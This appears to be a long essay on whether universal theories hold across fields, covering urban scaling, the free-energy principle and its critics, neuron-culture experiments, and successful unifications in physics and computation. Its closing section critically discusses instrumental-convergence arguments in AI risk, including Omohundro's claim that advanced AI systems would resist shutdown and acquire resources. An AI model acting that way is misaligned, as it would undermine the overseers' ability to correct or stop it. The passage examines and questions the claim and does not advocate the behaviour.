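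The scaling law is still useful for comparing cities, a use that *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2010) recommends. If a city of 1 million produces $50,000 per person and the exponent is 1.15, a city of 2 million should produce about $55,500 per person. A city of 2 million that produces $54,000 per person is therefore doing slightly worse than expected for its size. *Nested economies of scale in global city mass* (Huang and Lu, 2025) extends the measurements to the mass of the built environment.

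### One mechanism or one equation?

For total output, animals and cities differ in the most basic respect. Life slows down in larger animals, while larger cities have faster walkers and more patents per person, and *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* puts the two in separate classes for this reason. The difference matters in the growth equation that West and his colleagues used for both:

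$$\frac{dN}{dt} = cN^{\beta} - kN$$

The first term is the energy or wealth available for growth and the second is the cost of upkeep. When *β* is 3/4, upkeep eventually equals the supply and the animal stops growing, as in von Bertalanffy's equation for fish. When *β* is 1.15, a city large enough to grow does so ever faster, reaching infinite size in a finite time. If growth starts at 2% a year and upkeep is negligible, this takes about 333 years. Since no city can do this, Bettencourt and colleagues proposed in 2007 that major innovations restart the process at ever shorter intervals. This can't be tested as stated, because nearly any period of growth has some innovation near its beginning.

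Infrastructure, like biology, has an exponent below 1, but the theory of blood vessels predicts an exponent above 1 when applied to a city with its residents as the endpoints. In that theory, eight times as many capillaries need 16 times as much blood, so the network grows faster than the number of endpoints it serves. In the 2007 data, roads and cables grow more slowly than the population. Bettencourt's 2013 theory avoids this problem by using a different mechanism, in which people who live closer together need less road between them. That mechanism doesn't involve a heart, capillaries or a rule about equal cross-sections, so even if the 2013 theory is right about cities, its success would not support the theory of blood vessels.

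## Can the free-energy principle be tested?

West's theories of animals and cities start from physical parts, such as capillaries and roads, which researchers can measure. Karl Friston's free-energy principle assumes less about a system and covers far more. Experiments cannot refute the principle itself, but they can test the particular models researchers build with it. One of these models has predicted how neurons in a dish learn, but a standard kind of neural network model, defined without reference to free energy, makes the same predictions.

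### From the brain to every "thing"

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* divides the history into two phases. The early argument, from 2006, was informal. An animal survives only in a narrow range of conditions, so it must avoid sensations that are very improbable for its kind. It usually can't calculate that improbability, because that means considering every possible cause of what it senses. Friston suggested that brains instead reduce variational free energy, a quantity that they can calculate and that is never smaller than the improbability.

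In 2013 Friston restated the argument mathematically for any randomly disturbed system that has a boundary and settles into a steady pattern. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019), he attempted "a theory of every 'thing'", a phrase he called tongue in cheek, and treated quantum, statistical and classical mechanics as special cases. He also described zooming in from a planet to a city, a commuter, a brain and a cell, each of which has a boundary and is made of smaller things with boundaries.

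### Surprise plus error

Let *o* be an observation and *c* its possible causes. A *generative model* gives the probability *p*(*o*, *c*) of each combination, and *q*(*c*) is the system's current belief about the cause. Free energy is

$$F = \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(o,c)}$$

Since *p*(*o*, *c*) equals *p*(*c* | *o*) × *p*(*o*), and the beliefs add up to 1, this splits into two parts:

$$F = -\ln p(o) + \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c\mid o)}$$

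The first part of free energy is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. The second part measures how far the belief is from the answer that Bayes' rule gives. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy, the sum of the two parts, can never be less than surprise.

Suppose an owl hears a rustle that could have come from a mouse or the wind, each equally likely beforehand. A mouse makes such a sound with probability 0.8 and the wind with probability 0.2. The overall probability of the sound is 0.5, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance that the sound came from a mouse.

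| Belief that it is a mouse | Surprise | Error of the belief | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.693 | 0.832 | 1.525 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 95% | 0.693 | 0.094 | 0.787 |

An owl that starts with 50% confidence in a belief can lower its free energy from 0.92 nats to a minimum of 0.69 nats by revising that belief. If the owl becomes overconfident, its free energy rises again.

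An animal can lower the surprise itself only by changing what it senses. This is the idea behind *active inference*, a theory in which animals choose actions they expect to bring probable and informative observations. The model represents goals as expectations. If a person's model makes warmth very probable and they feel cold, they can reduce the surprise by putting on a coat.

Critics have long asked why animals that minimise surprise don't sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and others have replied that an animal's model doesn't expect a life in dark rooms, so staying in one would be surprising. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory hard to test if the only evidence for what an animal expects is what it does. Utility theory has the same problem, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if one can choose the function afterwards.

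### What counts as a boundary

The principle defines a boundary statistically, as a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of states that makes the inside and the outside independent once we know the state of the blanket. For a cell, the blanket might be the membrane. Anyone who knew the membrane's exact state would then learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside doesn't influence directly, and active states, which the outside doesn't influence directly.

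Something can carry all the influence between inside and outside without being a Markov blanket. Suppose that outside air warms or cools a wall, that the wall slowly warms or cools a small room, and that the room has no noticeable effect on the wall. If the wall is now at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the wall has probably been cooling, so it is probably cold outside. A room at 17 °C would instead suggest that the wall has been warming and that it is hot outside. So even when we know the wall's temperature, we can still learn something about the weather from the room's temperature.

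Friston's 2013 paper described the Markov blanket in terms of which states influence which others, while later papers used statistical independence. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other. For each condition, they constructed a system that meets it but breaks the other.

### Does the mathematics work?

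The central step in the 2013 argument was the free energy lemma, the claim that a system's internal states encode a belief about the world outside it, and that its internal and active states change as if to reduce the free energy of that belief. The internal states would therefore appear to have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues found counterexamples, even for systems that meet both definitions of a blanket. They also found a gap in the argument that the belief must be correct. The lemma requires the slope of the error to be zero, from which the 2013 paper concluded that the error itself is zero. But an error that is always 5 nats also has zero slope, and the system then moves exactly as it would with a perfect belief. Biehl and colleagues showed that the error can be arbitrarily large.

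Later papers by Friston and others used a different belief, which depends on the most probable internal state for a given state of the blanket. Biehl and colleagues accept that their counterexamples don't apply to it. But the blanket's state determines that most probable internal state, which therefore can't contain any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. For this reason, they question how far the inside, rather than the boundary, holds the belief. They don't claim to have refuted the general idea, and their criticism doesn't apply to models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy.

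Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the principle's two conditions hold in the simplest systems to which it might apply, which have weak, linear connections and random noise. Such a system must have a Markov blanket, and the circulating part of its motion, like water swirling around a drain rather than falling towards it, must not link its inside to its outside. Both conditions held only for a very narrow range of connection strengths, in which perception and action mirror each other in a way that is highly unusual for living things.

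Their other objection is that the principle describes only the average direction in which internal states move when the blanket is in a particular state. Suppose someone repeatedly fills a bath and then empties it at the same speed. Averaged over all the moments when the bath is half full, the water level isn't changing. At any one of those moments it is rising or falling, and to know which, we need to know what happened a minute earlier. Aguilera and colleagues found that, in their linear systems, discarding the history in this way made the free energy uninformative about what any one system would do. Two of these critics also wrote the *Mathematical Walkthrough*, so it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders who misunderstood the theory.

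Some replies conceded a good deal. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) found the critics' derivations that he discussed largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the version based on momentary states is wrong for certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version based on whole paths through time would apply much more widely. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most probable state moves, but thought that Aguilera and colleagues had misread the relation between surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. Another comment, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), addressed Markov blankets.

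The change from states to paths solves the problem with the wall. Given a complete record of the wall's temperature, we learn nothing more about the weather from the room. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a thesis Friston co-supervised, Da Costa (2023) calls this the proper way to define a boundary. According to a "sparse coupling conjecture", a system with a blanket over paths also has one over momentary states if it is complicated enough, but mathematicians have proved this only in part. Da Costa recalls that when he began, the principle was "a physicist's intuition that did not yet admit rigorous mathematical and physical underpinnings".

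Theorems normally improve under criticism, but by 2019 Friston was already presenting the principle as a theory of every thing, and psychologists and biologists were citing it to support claims about neurons, bacteria and plants. Aguilera and colleagues point out that these claims don't entirely depend on the core mathematics, though they get much of their intellectual and rhetorical support from it.

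### Two meanings of "blanket"

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that the mathematics of Markov blankets supports their use only as a modelling tool, and that treating a blanket as a real boundary takes extra philosophical assumptions. The paper calls the modelling tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used the term "Markov blanket" for a feature of a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world. In a simple model where smoking causes tar in the lungs and tar causes cancer, tar is a Pearl blanket. It separates the other two variables, because once the amount of tar is known, smoking gives no further information about cancer. This doesn't make tar the boundary of a living thing, and tar stops separating the two variables if a modeller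 adds another route from smoking to cancer.

Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston replied to this kind of criticism in the same year. They argued that using the principle doesn't involve mistaking the map for the territory, because the principle is a model of things that themselves model their surroundings. This works as a defence of the principle as a way of describing systems. It is less help in deciding whether a cell really has beliefs, since the *Mathematical Walkthrough* also gives convection rolls in a heated fluid as an example of the kind of steady state the principle covers. The principle's proponents cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem as an ancestor, and "belief" can mean as little in the principle as "model" did in the theorem.

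### Is it like the principle of least action?

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, which Friston wrote with Da Costa and others, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and likens it to the principle of least action. Nobody can learn how to throw a ball from the principle of least action alone, but a physicist who knows the forces can use it to calculate the ball's path. In this comparison, a generative model corresponds to the forces.

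Logically, the comparison is fair. Physicists can write many imaginary laws in the form of least action, so the form alone predicts little. But physicists can also measure a force in one experiment and use it to predict the result of another. A pendulum one metre long takes about 2.01 seconds to swing there and back, which means that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second every second. The same number, without adjustment, predicts that a ball thrown upwards at 10 metres per second will return to the hand after 2.04 seconds.

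Generative models haven't yet carried over in this way. A model of a rat's neurons doesn't determine the model for a bacterium or a shopper, so success with one gives little reason to expect success with another. If biologists could estimate an animal's model from one task and use it unchanged to predict the animal's behaviour in a very different task, the comparison with least action would be much stronger.

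A footnote in the same paper credits Beren Millidge, a critic of the principle, with a possibly better comparison, Noether's theorem. That theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities. For example, energy is conserved if the laws of motion don't change over time. Like the free-energy principle, the theorem is a conditional statement that no experiment could refute, but physicists can check independently whether a system has the symmetry. The equivalent check for the free-energy principle would be to measure whether real organisms have Markov blankets and steady states of the required kind. The principle's proponents accept that it may be falsifiable in this sense, as a claim about a specific class of things. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly, for instance, meets the steady-state condition only over periods that are short compared with its life.

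The principle by itself, then, is not testable, but the process theories that people derive with its help can be tested. These theories describe how a brain might implement the principle. They include active inference and predictive coding, in which higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send back only the errors. Versions of predictive coding are older than the principle, so evidence for predictive coding would not be evidence that free energy explains everything else.

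### Neurons in a dish

The most careful test so far is in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023), which Friston co-authored. The researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and delivered electrical pulses through 32 of them. The pulses depended on two hidden sources that switched on and off at random. At each step, half of the 32 electrodes copied source 1 with 75% probability and source 2 with 25% probability, and the other half did the reverse. The neurons therefore received only a mixture of the two sources.

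Each of the 100 training sessions had 256 steps, one per second, followed by a rest of about four minutes. Over the sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning reduced the effect.

Isomura and colleagues recognised that describing this as inference would prove little, since the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they fitted a model to the first 10 sessions and used it to predict the other 90. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted over 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. The 4% is a ratio of squares, so the typical error could be up to a fifth of the strengths' typical size. A forecast of no change would also score well if the strengths changed little during training, so judging this error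 requires knowing how much they changed.

The researchers also changed how excitable the cells were. In their model, a neuron's firing threshold represents its prior belief about how often a source is on. In simulations, setting this prior to 20% or 80% instead of the true 50% disrupted learning. In the dish, diazepam, which made the cells less active, and bicuculline, which made them more active, also disrupted learning.

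This meets the requirement to predict before looking at the data, but does much less well on the requirement that a rival should predict something different. Isomura and colleagues started from a standard model of a neural network, worked out the quantity that its activity reduces, and showed that this quantity has the same form as free energy. The resulting learning rule combines two familiar mechanisms, *Hebbian plasticity*, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, and *homeostatic plasticity*, which keeps overall activity within bounds. A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could write down the same network and rule, and would make the same predictions.

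The main result is also to be expected for a simple reason, which is that electrodes that mostly copy source 1 tend to pulse together, so a neuron that responds to a few of them will strengthen its connections to the rest. The group's 2015 paper, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, attributed the learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity while calling it entirely consistent with the free-energy principle. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then compared the cultures' responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Almost any account of learning also predicts that drugs will disrupt it if they make cells far too active or too quiet.

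Isomura and colleagues reply that simple Hebbian rules can't separate the sources, and that the principle is needed to find the right balance between the two kinds of plasticity. The principle may well have helped them find it, but a rule can be correct whatever led someone to propose it. Their own proof of equivalence also means that the data can't favour the Bayesian description over the network description. A recent review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the 2023 work the most direct evidence yet of this kind of inference in cultures. That assessment is reasonable for the model, which *held in a limited field*, but not for a law that covers every thing with a boundary.

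Another well-known experiment has a similar difficulty. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simplified version of Pong. When the cells' activity moved the paddle to the ball, they received a predictable pulse, and when they missed, they received unpredictable ones. If neurons act to avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball, and the cultures' play did improve within five minutes. The design was clever because predictability was the cells' only reward. But in 2017 Lana Sinapayen and colleagues had shown in simulations that networks with an ordinary plasticity rule learn behaviour that stops outside stimulation. Unpredictable pulses might likewise disrupt the activity that led to a miss, so that activity that leads to hits lasts longer. England's "rattling" robots, which had no neurons, stayed in calm arrangements for much the same reason.

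### Tests against rivals

Researchers have designed at least one experiment to distinguish predictive coding from a simpler theory. Neurons respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, an effect called adaptation, so a strong response to a new stimulus needn't involve prediction. In a 2024 preprint, Jacob Westerberg and colleagues reported recordings from mice and monkeys that had become used to seeing three identical images followed by a different one, so the change was expected. Occasionally all four images were the same, which was unexpected but involved no change.

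Neurons should respond strongly to the expected change if adaptation drives their responses, and to the unexpected repetition if predictive coding does. Neurons in sensory areas mostly responded as adaptation predicts, and responses to the broken pattern appeared mainly in higher areas. This counts against versions of predictive coding in which prediction errors arise at every level of the sensory system, but a modeller can still place the predictions in higher areas.

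Researchers have also used active inference to train artificial agents. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, compared a version of it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. This version eventually did better than two standard methods at balancing a pole, and it also did better at swinging up a jointed arm, but it did clearly worse than a basic reinforcement learning method at landing a simulated spacecraft. Such results show that active inference is usable for training artificial agents, but they don't show that animals use it.

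More recent work links the principle to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that uses a quantity called Φ to measure how much information a whole system yields beyond what its parts yield separately. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) describes experiments on cultured neurons in which Φ closely followed Bayesian surprise, a measure of how much a belief changes (the rank correlation was 0.879, where 1 is perfect). Kearney argues that both theories rest on the same mathematics and thinks this may explain the correlation. If so, the correlation is weaker evidence for either theory. Both quantities might also rise and fall with how strongly the network is changing, which any account of learning would allow.

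Kearney also mentions *adversarial collaborations*, in which supporters of competing theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts. Researchers have compared active inference this way with integrated information theory and with neurorepresentationalism, which treats conscious experience as the brain's best current picture of the body and the world. The method meets two requirements of a fair test, that the predictions come before the experiment and that they differ. But it can't settle the status of the free-energy principle, because if active inference lost, its supporters could give it up and look for another process theory in which free energy is minimised.

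## Why did the tools outlast the universal laws?

Like the free-energy principle, most of the earlier frameworks left behind tools but no established universal law:

| Framework | Universal claim | Verdict on its cross-domain predictions | Tool left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Purpose is negative feedback | Not testable as stated; the analysis of unstable loops held in a limited field | Feedback analysis of machines and reflexes |
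| General systems theory | Organisms and societies share growth laws | Not testable as stated | Growth curves for fish stocks |
| Information theory outside engineering | Minds and cells are channels with a measurable capacity | Failed for a fixed mental capacity; efficient coding held in a limited field | Measurement in bits, sequence logos, Fitts's law |
| Catastrophe theory | A few shapes describe all sudden change | Held in a limited field | Landscapes for developing cells |
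| Thermodynamics of self-organization | One quantity determines how matter with energy flowing through it settles | Failed far from equilibrium | Models of chemical oscillation |
| Santa Fe complexity science | All complex adaptive systems share principles | Failed for the number of cell types | Agent-based models, genetic algorithms |
| Self-organized criticality | Slowly loaded systems tune themselves to a critical point | Failed as a general law; held for some systems | Models of avalanches |
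| Scale-free networks | Networks of every kind share one pattern of links | Failed | Growth models for citations |
| Scaling theory | One exponent for all organisms, a few for all cities | Failed for organisms; held in part for cities | Comparing a city with what its size predicts |
| Free-energy principle | Everything with a boundary acts as if it reduces free energy | Not testable as stated; one model of neurons held in a limited field | Active inference models |

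The tools lasted because people kept using them where they worked. A tool only has to work on the system its user is studying, and the user can usually check whether it does. A universal law also has to hold in systems that nobody has checked, and the laws mostly failed because their conditions didn't hold in the new fields where people applied them.

### Tools mistaken for laws

In *The Chaoplexity Delusion*, Horgan (2024) describes cybernetics, catastrophe theory, chaos and complexity as tools like integrals and matrices, useful in some contexts and not in others. He thinks scientists with a new tool naturally expect it to solve every problem. He was responding to the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder, who thought new mathematics might reveal a law of how complexity arises, and Tim Palmer, who wanted to rebuild physics on fractals, shapes that look similar at every magnification. Horgan replied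 that although a simple rule generates the endlessly detailed Mandelbrot set, it doesn't follow that simple rules generate brains or stock markets.

His description fits the table well. Even Rosser, who objected to Horgan's dismissal of catastrophe theory, mostly defended particular applications of it. But calling the frameworks tools doesn't explain why they never became laws. Horgan relies on Philip Anderson for that explanation.

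Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with nitrogen at its tip. The basic laws don't favour either orientation of the pyramid, and the nitrogen passes through the base so easily that the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride, which has the same shape but heavier atoms, also turns inside out in theory, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. The same laws apply to all three molecules, but to describe sugar a chemist needs the idea of a molecule with a permanent shape. Physicists also took 30 years to explain superconductors, which carry current without resistance, even though they already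 had all the basic laws they needed. Anderson concluded that each level of organisation needs its own concepts and laws, so psychology isn't just applied biology, or biology applied chemistry.

This is a strong argument against deriving psychology from physics but a weaker argument against shared laws, because two fields that each need their own principles might need the same one. Anderson wrote only that there "may well be" no useful parallel between complexity in simple matter and complexity in cultures.

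The theory of superconductors itself transferred successfully to particle physics. Anderson (1991) recounts in *Is Complexity Physics?* that Yoichiro Nambu, Peter Higgs and other particle physicists used a similar theory to unify particles and forces. In 1972, Anderson had not been sure whether this analogy was deep or specious. The theory that grew out of the analogy predicted the masses of the W and Z particles, and in 1983 physicists at CERN found that both masses were close to the predicted values.

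### Equations without their conditions

Humphreys (2019) argues in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* that transferring an equation to another field is justified only if the assumptions it follows from hold there. He calls an equation with no empirical content a formal template. Scientists in the new field can check whether the template's assumptions hold for their subject.

One of his examples is the Lotka–Volterra equations for prey, *x*, and predators, *y*:

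$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a - by)x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (hx - c)y$$

Vito Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the upper Adriatic when the First World War reduced fishing. In his equations, prey multiply at the rate *a* when left alone, predators die off at the rate *c* when they have no prey, and *b* and *h* measure how meetings between them affect prey and predators respectively. Over a full cycle, prey average *c*/*h* and predators average *a*/*b*. Fishing that removes both at a rate *f* lowers *a* and raises *c* by *f*. If *a* is 0.6, *c* is 0.4, *b* is 0.02, *h* is 0.01 and *f* is 0.2, the sea holds an average of 60 prey and 20 predators. When fishing stops, the averages become 40 and 30, so the predators' share rises from 25% to 43%.

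In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin modelled booms and slumps with equations of the predator-prey form, treating employment as the prey and labour's share of national income as the predator. When jobs are plentiful, wages rise, which cuts profits and investment until jobs become scarce. Humphreys points out that Goodwin derived his equations from economic assumptions. He could still take the methods for solving them from ecology. Those methods remain valid whatever the variables represent, which is a large part of why tools survive a move between fields.

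This convenience also encourages careless transfers. *Model templates* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2023) reports Humphreys's earlier view that a small stock of equations recurs across the sciences mainly because people can solve them. It adds that a template usually brings a general idea with it, such as competition or synchronisation, which suggests where to try it next. This is a good way to find hypotheses, but they still need to be tested. Sidney Redner tested the assumption behind preferential attachment on more than a million citations in the *Physical Review* journals and found that it held for papers with up to about 100 citations. Humphreys finds no conclusive evidence that the assumption is right for the World Wide Web.

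Unmet conditions explain more of the cases in the table than any other reason. Zeeman's prisons had no known potential function, people in reaction-time experiments didn't code long blocks of signals, and engineers don't connect routers at random. James Grier Miller's overload experiments are an exception. The condition for a ceiling on output held at every level he tested, but the shared curve still revealed little about any of those levels.

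### Lost content, common patterns and rewards

Boulding's warning that theories lose content as they become more general fits both the free-energy principle and synergetics, a framework that the German physicist Hermann Haken developed in the 1970s. In the theory of phase transitions, an order parameter is a precisely defined quantity, such as the magnetisation of a magnet, that shows how ordered a material is. Haken used the term more loosely and applied it to simple models of lasers, and Holme finds it unclear what anyone gained from giving up the precision. West's theory of metabolism did have content, because it predicted a definite exponent, but the measurements did not match it.

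Scale-free networks fit a different explanation: many mechanisms produce the same pattern. Humphreys notes that when different assumptions lead to the same template in two fields, scientists have unified the description without unifying the explanation. This explanation doesn't apply to Prigogine's rule of minimum entropy production, which failed on a simple circuit with a coil, where no rival mechanism was involved.

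Some critics suspect that reputation and funding rewarded broad claims. The boom in fractals supports them. Holme recounts that four years after Benoit Mandelbrot's popular 1982 book, there were complaints at *Physical Review Letters* that every third submission seemed to concern fractals, and that corporate laboratories invested heavily in basic research on them. But Anderson wrote in 1991 that hiring committees found it easier to choose people doing orthodox work, and that the new fields could leave funding agencies "vaguely disturbed or hostile". He was an enthusiast for complexity, so he had some reason to present it as embattled. Shannon is a clearer exception, because he used his fame to discourage the spread of his own theory. Even where rewards can help explain why a claim spread quickly, they don't explain why it turned out to be wrong.

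### Does unification explain?

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that scientists explain things by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many facts. But deriving a fact isn't always enough to explain it, so his view supports unifying frameworks less than it seems to. As Kitcher notes in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, we can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's elevation. We can also derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height.

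Kitcher also requires the patterns to be stringent: they must restrict what people can put into them. Without that requirement, "this is so because it is so" would be the greatest unification, since it covers every fact with a single pattern. "The animal did it because its model expected it to" is not much better unless someone has specified the model beforehand.

Margaret Morrison denies that unification is a form of explanatory power. *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a review of her book, discusses her example of James Clerk Maxwell, who brought electricity, magnetism and light into one theory without deciding which mechanical model of the ether (the assumed carrier of light waves) was right. The reviewer fairly objects that Morrison seems to accept only mechanical explanations and never states what she means by an explanation.

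Morrison also points out that Maxwell's theory was accepted only after Heinrich Hertz detected electromagnetic waves in 1887, not because it unified phenomena. The reviewer thinks nobody would disagree, and cites supersymmetric theories, which unify several forces but have no independent evidence. Maxwell's theory had some evidence much earlier. In the early 1860s he used electrical measurements to calculate that electromagnetic waves should travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second, close to the roughly 315,000 then measured for light. The theory had therefore passed a hard test in optics, a field outside the one where it began, whether or not it explained light.

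### Unifications that succeeded

Statistical mechanics, the theory of phase transitions and the theory of computation each cover systems that have little in common physically. In all three, theorists derived the conditions under which their results hold and obtained definite numbers. Experimenters could check these numbers in very different systems or, in computation, mathematicians could prove them.

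Statistical mechanics began with gases. In still air at a uniform temperature *T*, the number of molecules at height *h* is

$$n(h) = n(0)\,e^{-mgh/kT}$$

where *m* is the mass of a molecule, *g* is gravity and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The air therefore gets half as dense about every 5.5 kilometres. The derivation requires thermal equilibrium, but it does not require *m* to be the mass of a molecule. Around 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin tested the formula on microscopic grains of gum resin in water. Even allowing for buoyancy, each weighed over 100 million times as much as an air molecule, so their numbers should halve every few hundredths of a millimetre. He counted them under a microscope and found that they halved about every 0.03 mm.

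Perrin calculated from these counts that 18 grams of water contain about 6.8 × 10²³ molecules. Max Planck had already obtained 6.2 × 10²³ from the light that hot bodies give off, and the modern figure is 6.02 × 10²³. Physicists also know where the theory's usual methods stop working. They fail for glass, because its molecules get stuck before they reach equilibrium. In 1991, Anderson was still calling glass one of the deepest puzzles in physics.

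The theory of phase transitions explains why unlike materials behave alike near a critical point. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Model templates within and between disciplines*, follow its best-known model, which Ernst Ising published in 1925. Each atom on a grid points up or down, and neighbours have less energy when they point the same way. Heat disturbs this alignment. Ising found that a single line of atoms never becomes magnetic, and wrongly concluded that the same was true in two and three dimensions. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model exactly and found a critical temperature. Just below it, the magnetisation *M* follows

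$$M \propto |t|^{1/8}$$

where *t* is the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. Older theories gave an exponent of 1/2. If a material gets 100 times closer to its critical temperature, its magnetisation should fall by a factor of 1.8 with the new exponent and by a factor of 10 with the old one.

The same model describes a gas turning into a liquid if "up" means a square holds an atom and "down" means it is empty. In 1984, more than 30 years after theorists derived the exponent of 1/8, H. K. Kim and Moses Chan measured it in a single layer of methane on graphite. They used the difference in density between liquid and gas in place of magnetisation, and found 0.127, plus or minus 0.02.

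Here too, many mechanisms produce one pattern, but physicists can show why. They replace each block of nine atoms with one atom that points the way most of the nine do, then repeat the step on the new grid. At the critical temperature, most differences between materials fade with each repetition. Only a few features remain, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. This procedure, called renormalization, identifies which details matter. It also shows that the result holds only near the critical point. Farther away, the details matter again, and water and alcohol, for example, boil at different temperatures.

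Physicists have also applied the Ising model to segregated cities, replacing up and down spins with two ethnic groups and temperature with tolerance. Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that nothing like renormalization justifies this use, and that it is hard to find a meaningful equivalent for quantities such as specific heat. The model reproduces clustering that people already knew about. Holme makes a similar criticism of self-organized criticality, whose supporters borrowed the slogan that details don't matter, even though the shape of the grains mattered in the rice piles.

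The mathematics of magnets worked better for John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory. In *Magnets, Spins, and Neurons*, Knuuttila and Loettgers count the model as a successful transfer to neuroscience. Its simulated neurons are on or off, and each connection is equally strong in both directions. Because of that symmetry, the network has an energy that falls until the network settles, ideally on a stored memory. In 1985 physicists calculated that a large network of this kind can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, or 140 for 1,000 neurons, and simulations agreed. Connections in real brains are not generally symmetric, so the figure can't simply be carried over to a brain.

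The theory of computation rests on Alan Turing's 1936 description of a simple machine that follows step-by-step rules. Other definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent to his. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A similar limit applies to systems that don't look like computers, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The grid can carry out any computation, so no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether all the cells will eventually turn off.

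The theory also gives exact limits. A million names can be in 1,000,000! different orders, and comparing two names rules out at most half of those that remain in the worst case. Sorting the names therefore takes at least

$$\log_2(1{,}000{,}000!) \approx 18.5 \text{ million}$$

comparisons in the worst case, whether a clerk or a chip does it. The condition is that the sorter may only compare names in pairs. A clerk who puts cards into pigeonholes by their first letter doesn't meet it and can finish with fewer steps.

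These results are theorems, but the claim that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine can't is empirical. Nobody has built a counterexample. A stronger claim is that an ordinary computer can imitate any device without slowing down enormously. That has been in doubt since 1994, when Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers far faster than an ordinary computer can by any known method. Some enthusiasts make an even stronger claim, that everything in the universe is computation. Turing's theorems don't support it, and it can't be tested until someone specifies how a universe that wasn't computation would differ.

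## Which theories of optimization and agency in AI risk make similar claims?

Some arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rest on claims about anything that pursues goals, whether a person, a company or a program. These claims are as general as those of the earlier frameworks, and several come with theorems. No one has shown the theorems to be wrong, but they mostly describe ideal agents or give every possible goal equal weight. Developers train real AI systems by adjusting a network step by step to make the output they want more likely, and it is uncertain how many of the theorems' conditions the resulting systems meet.

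| Claim | What it requires | Where trained systems may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Very different goals lead to the same means, such as survival and resources | Goals that reach into the future, and the skill to see what serves them | Training may remove or outweigh these motives |
| Inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses | Situations that exploit the inconsistency | Behaviour can be consistent without aiming at anything |
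| Most reward functions favour keeping options open | Optimal behaviour in a fully specified environment | Developers choose the rewards, and behaviour is rarely optimal |
| To optimize is to move reliably towards a small set of states | A stated target and range of disturbances | Little, since researchers can test it directly |
| Capable general agents contain a model of their environment | Success at long sequences of goals | Success is uneven, and nobody can list the states of the real world |
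| The same principles govern agents of every size | Nobody has yet said | There is no theorem to apply |

### Drives and instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, avoid damage and acquire resources. By this argument, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro claimed that learning and self-improvement will lead almost every sufficiently powerful system to the same architecture.

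He called these tendencies drives, and said they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This is a large exception for a trained system, since training encourages some behaviour and discourages the rest. If a chess robot lets its owner switch it off, a defender of the theory can say that training counteracted the drive. Testing the claim requires specifying in advance what counts as counteracting a drive and how strong the drive should otherwise be.

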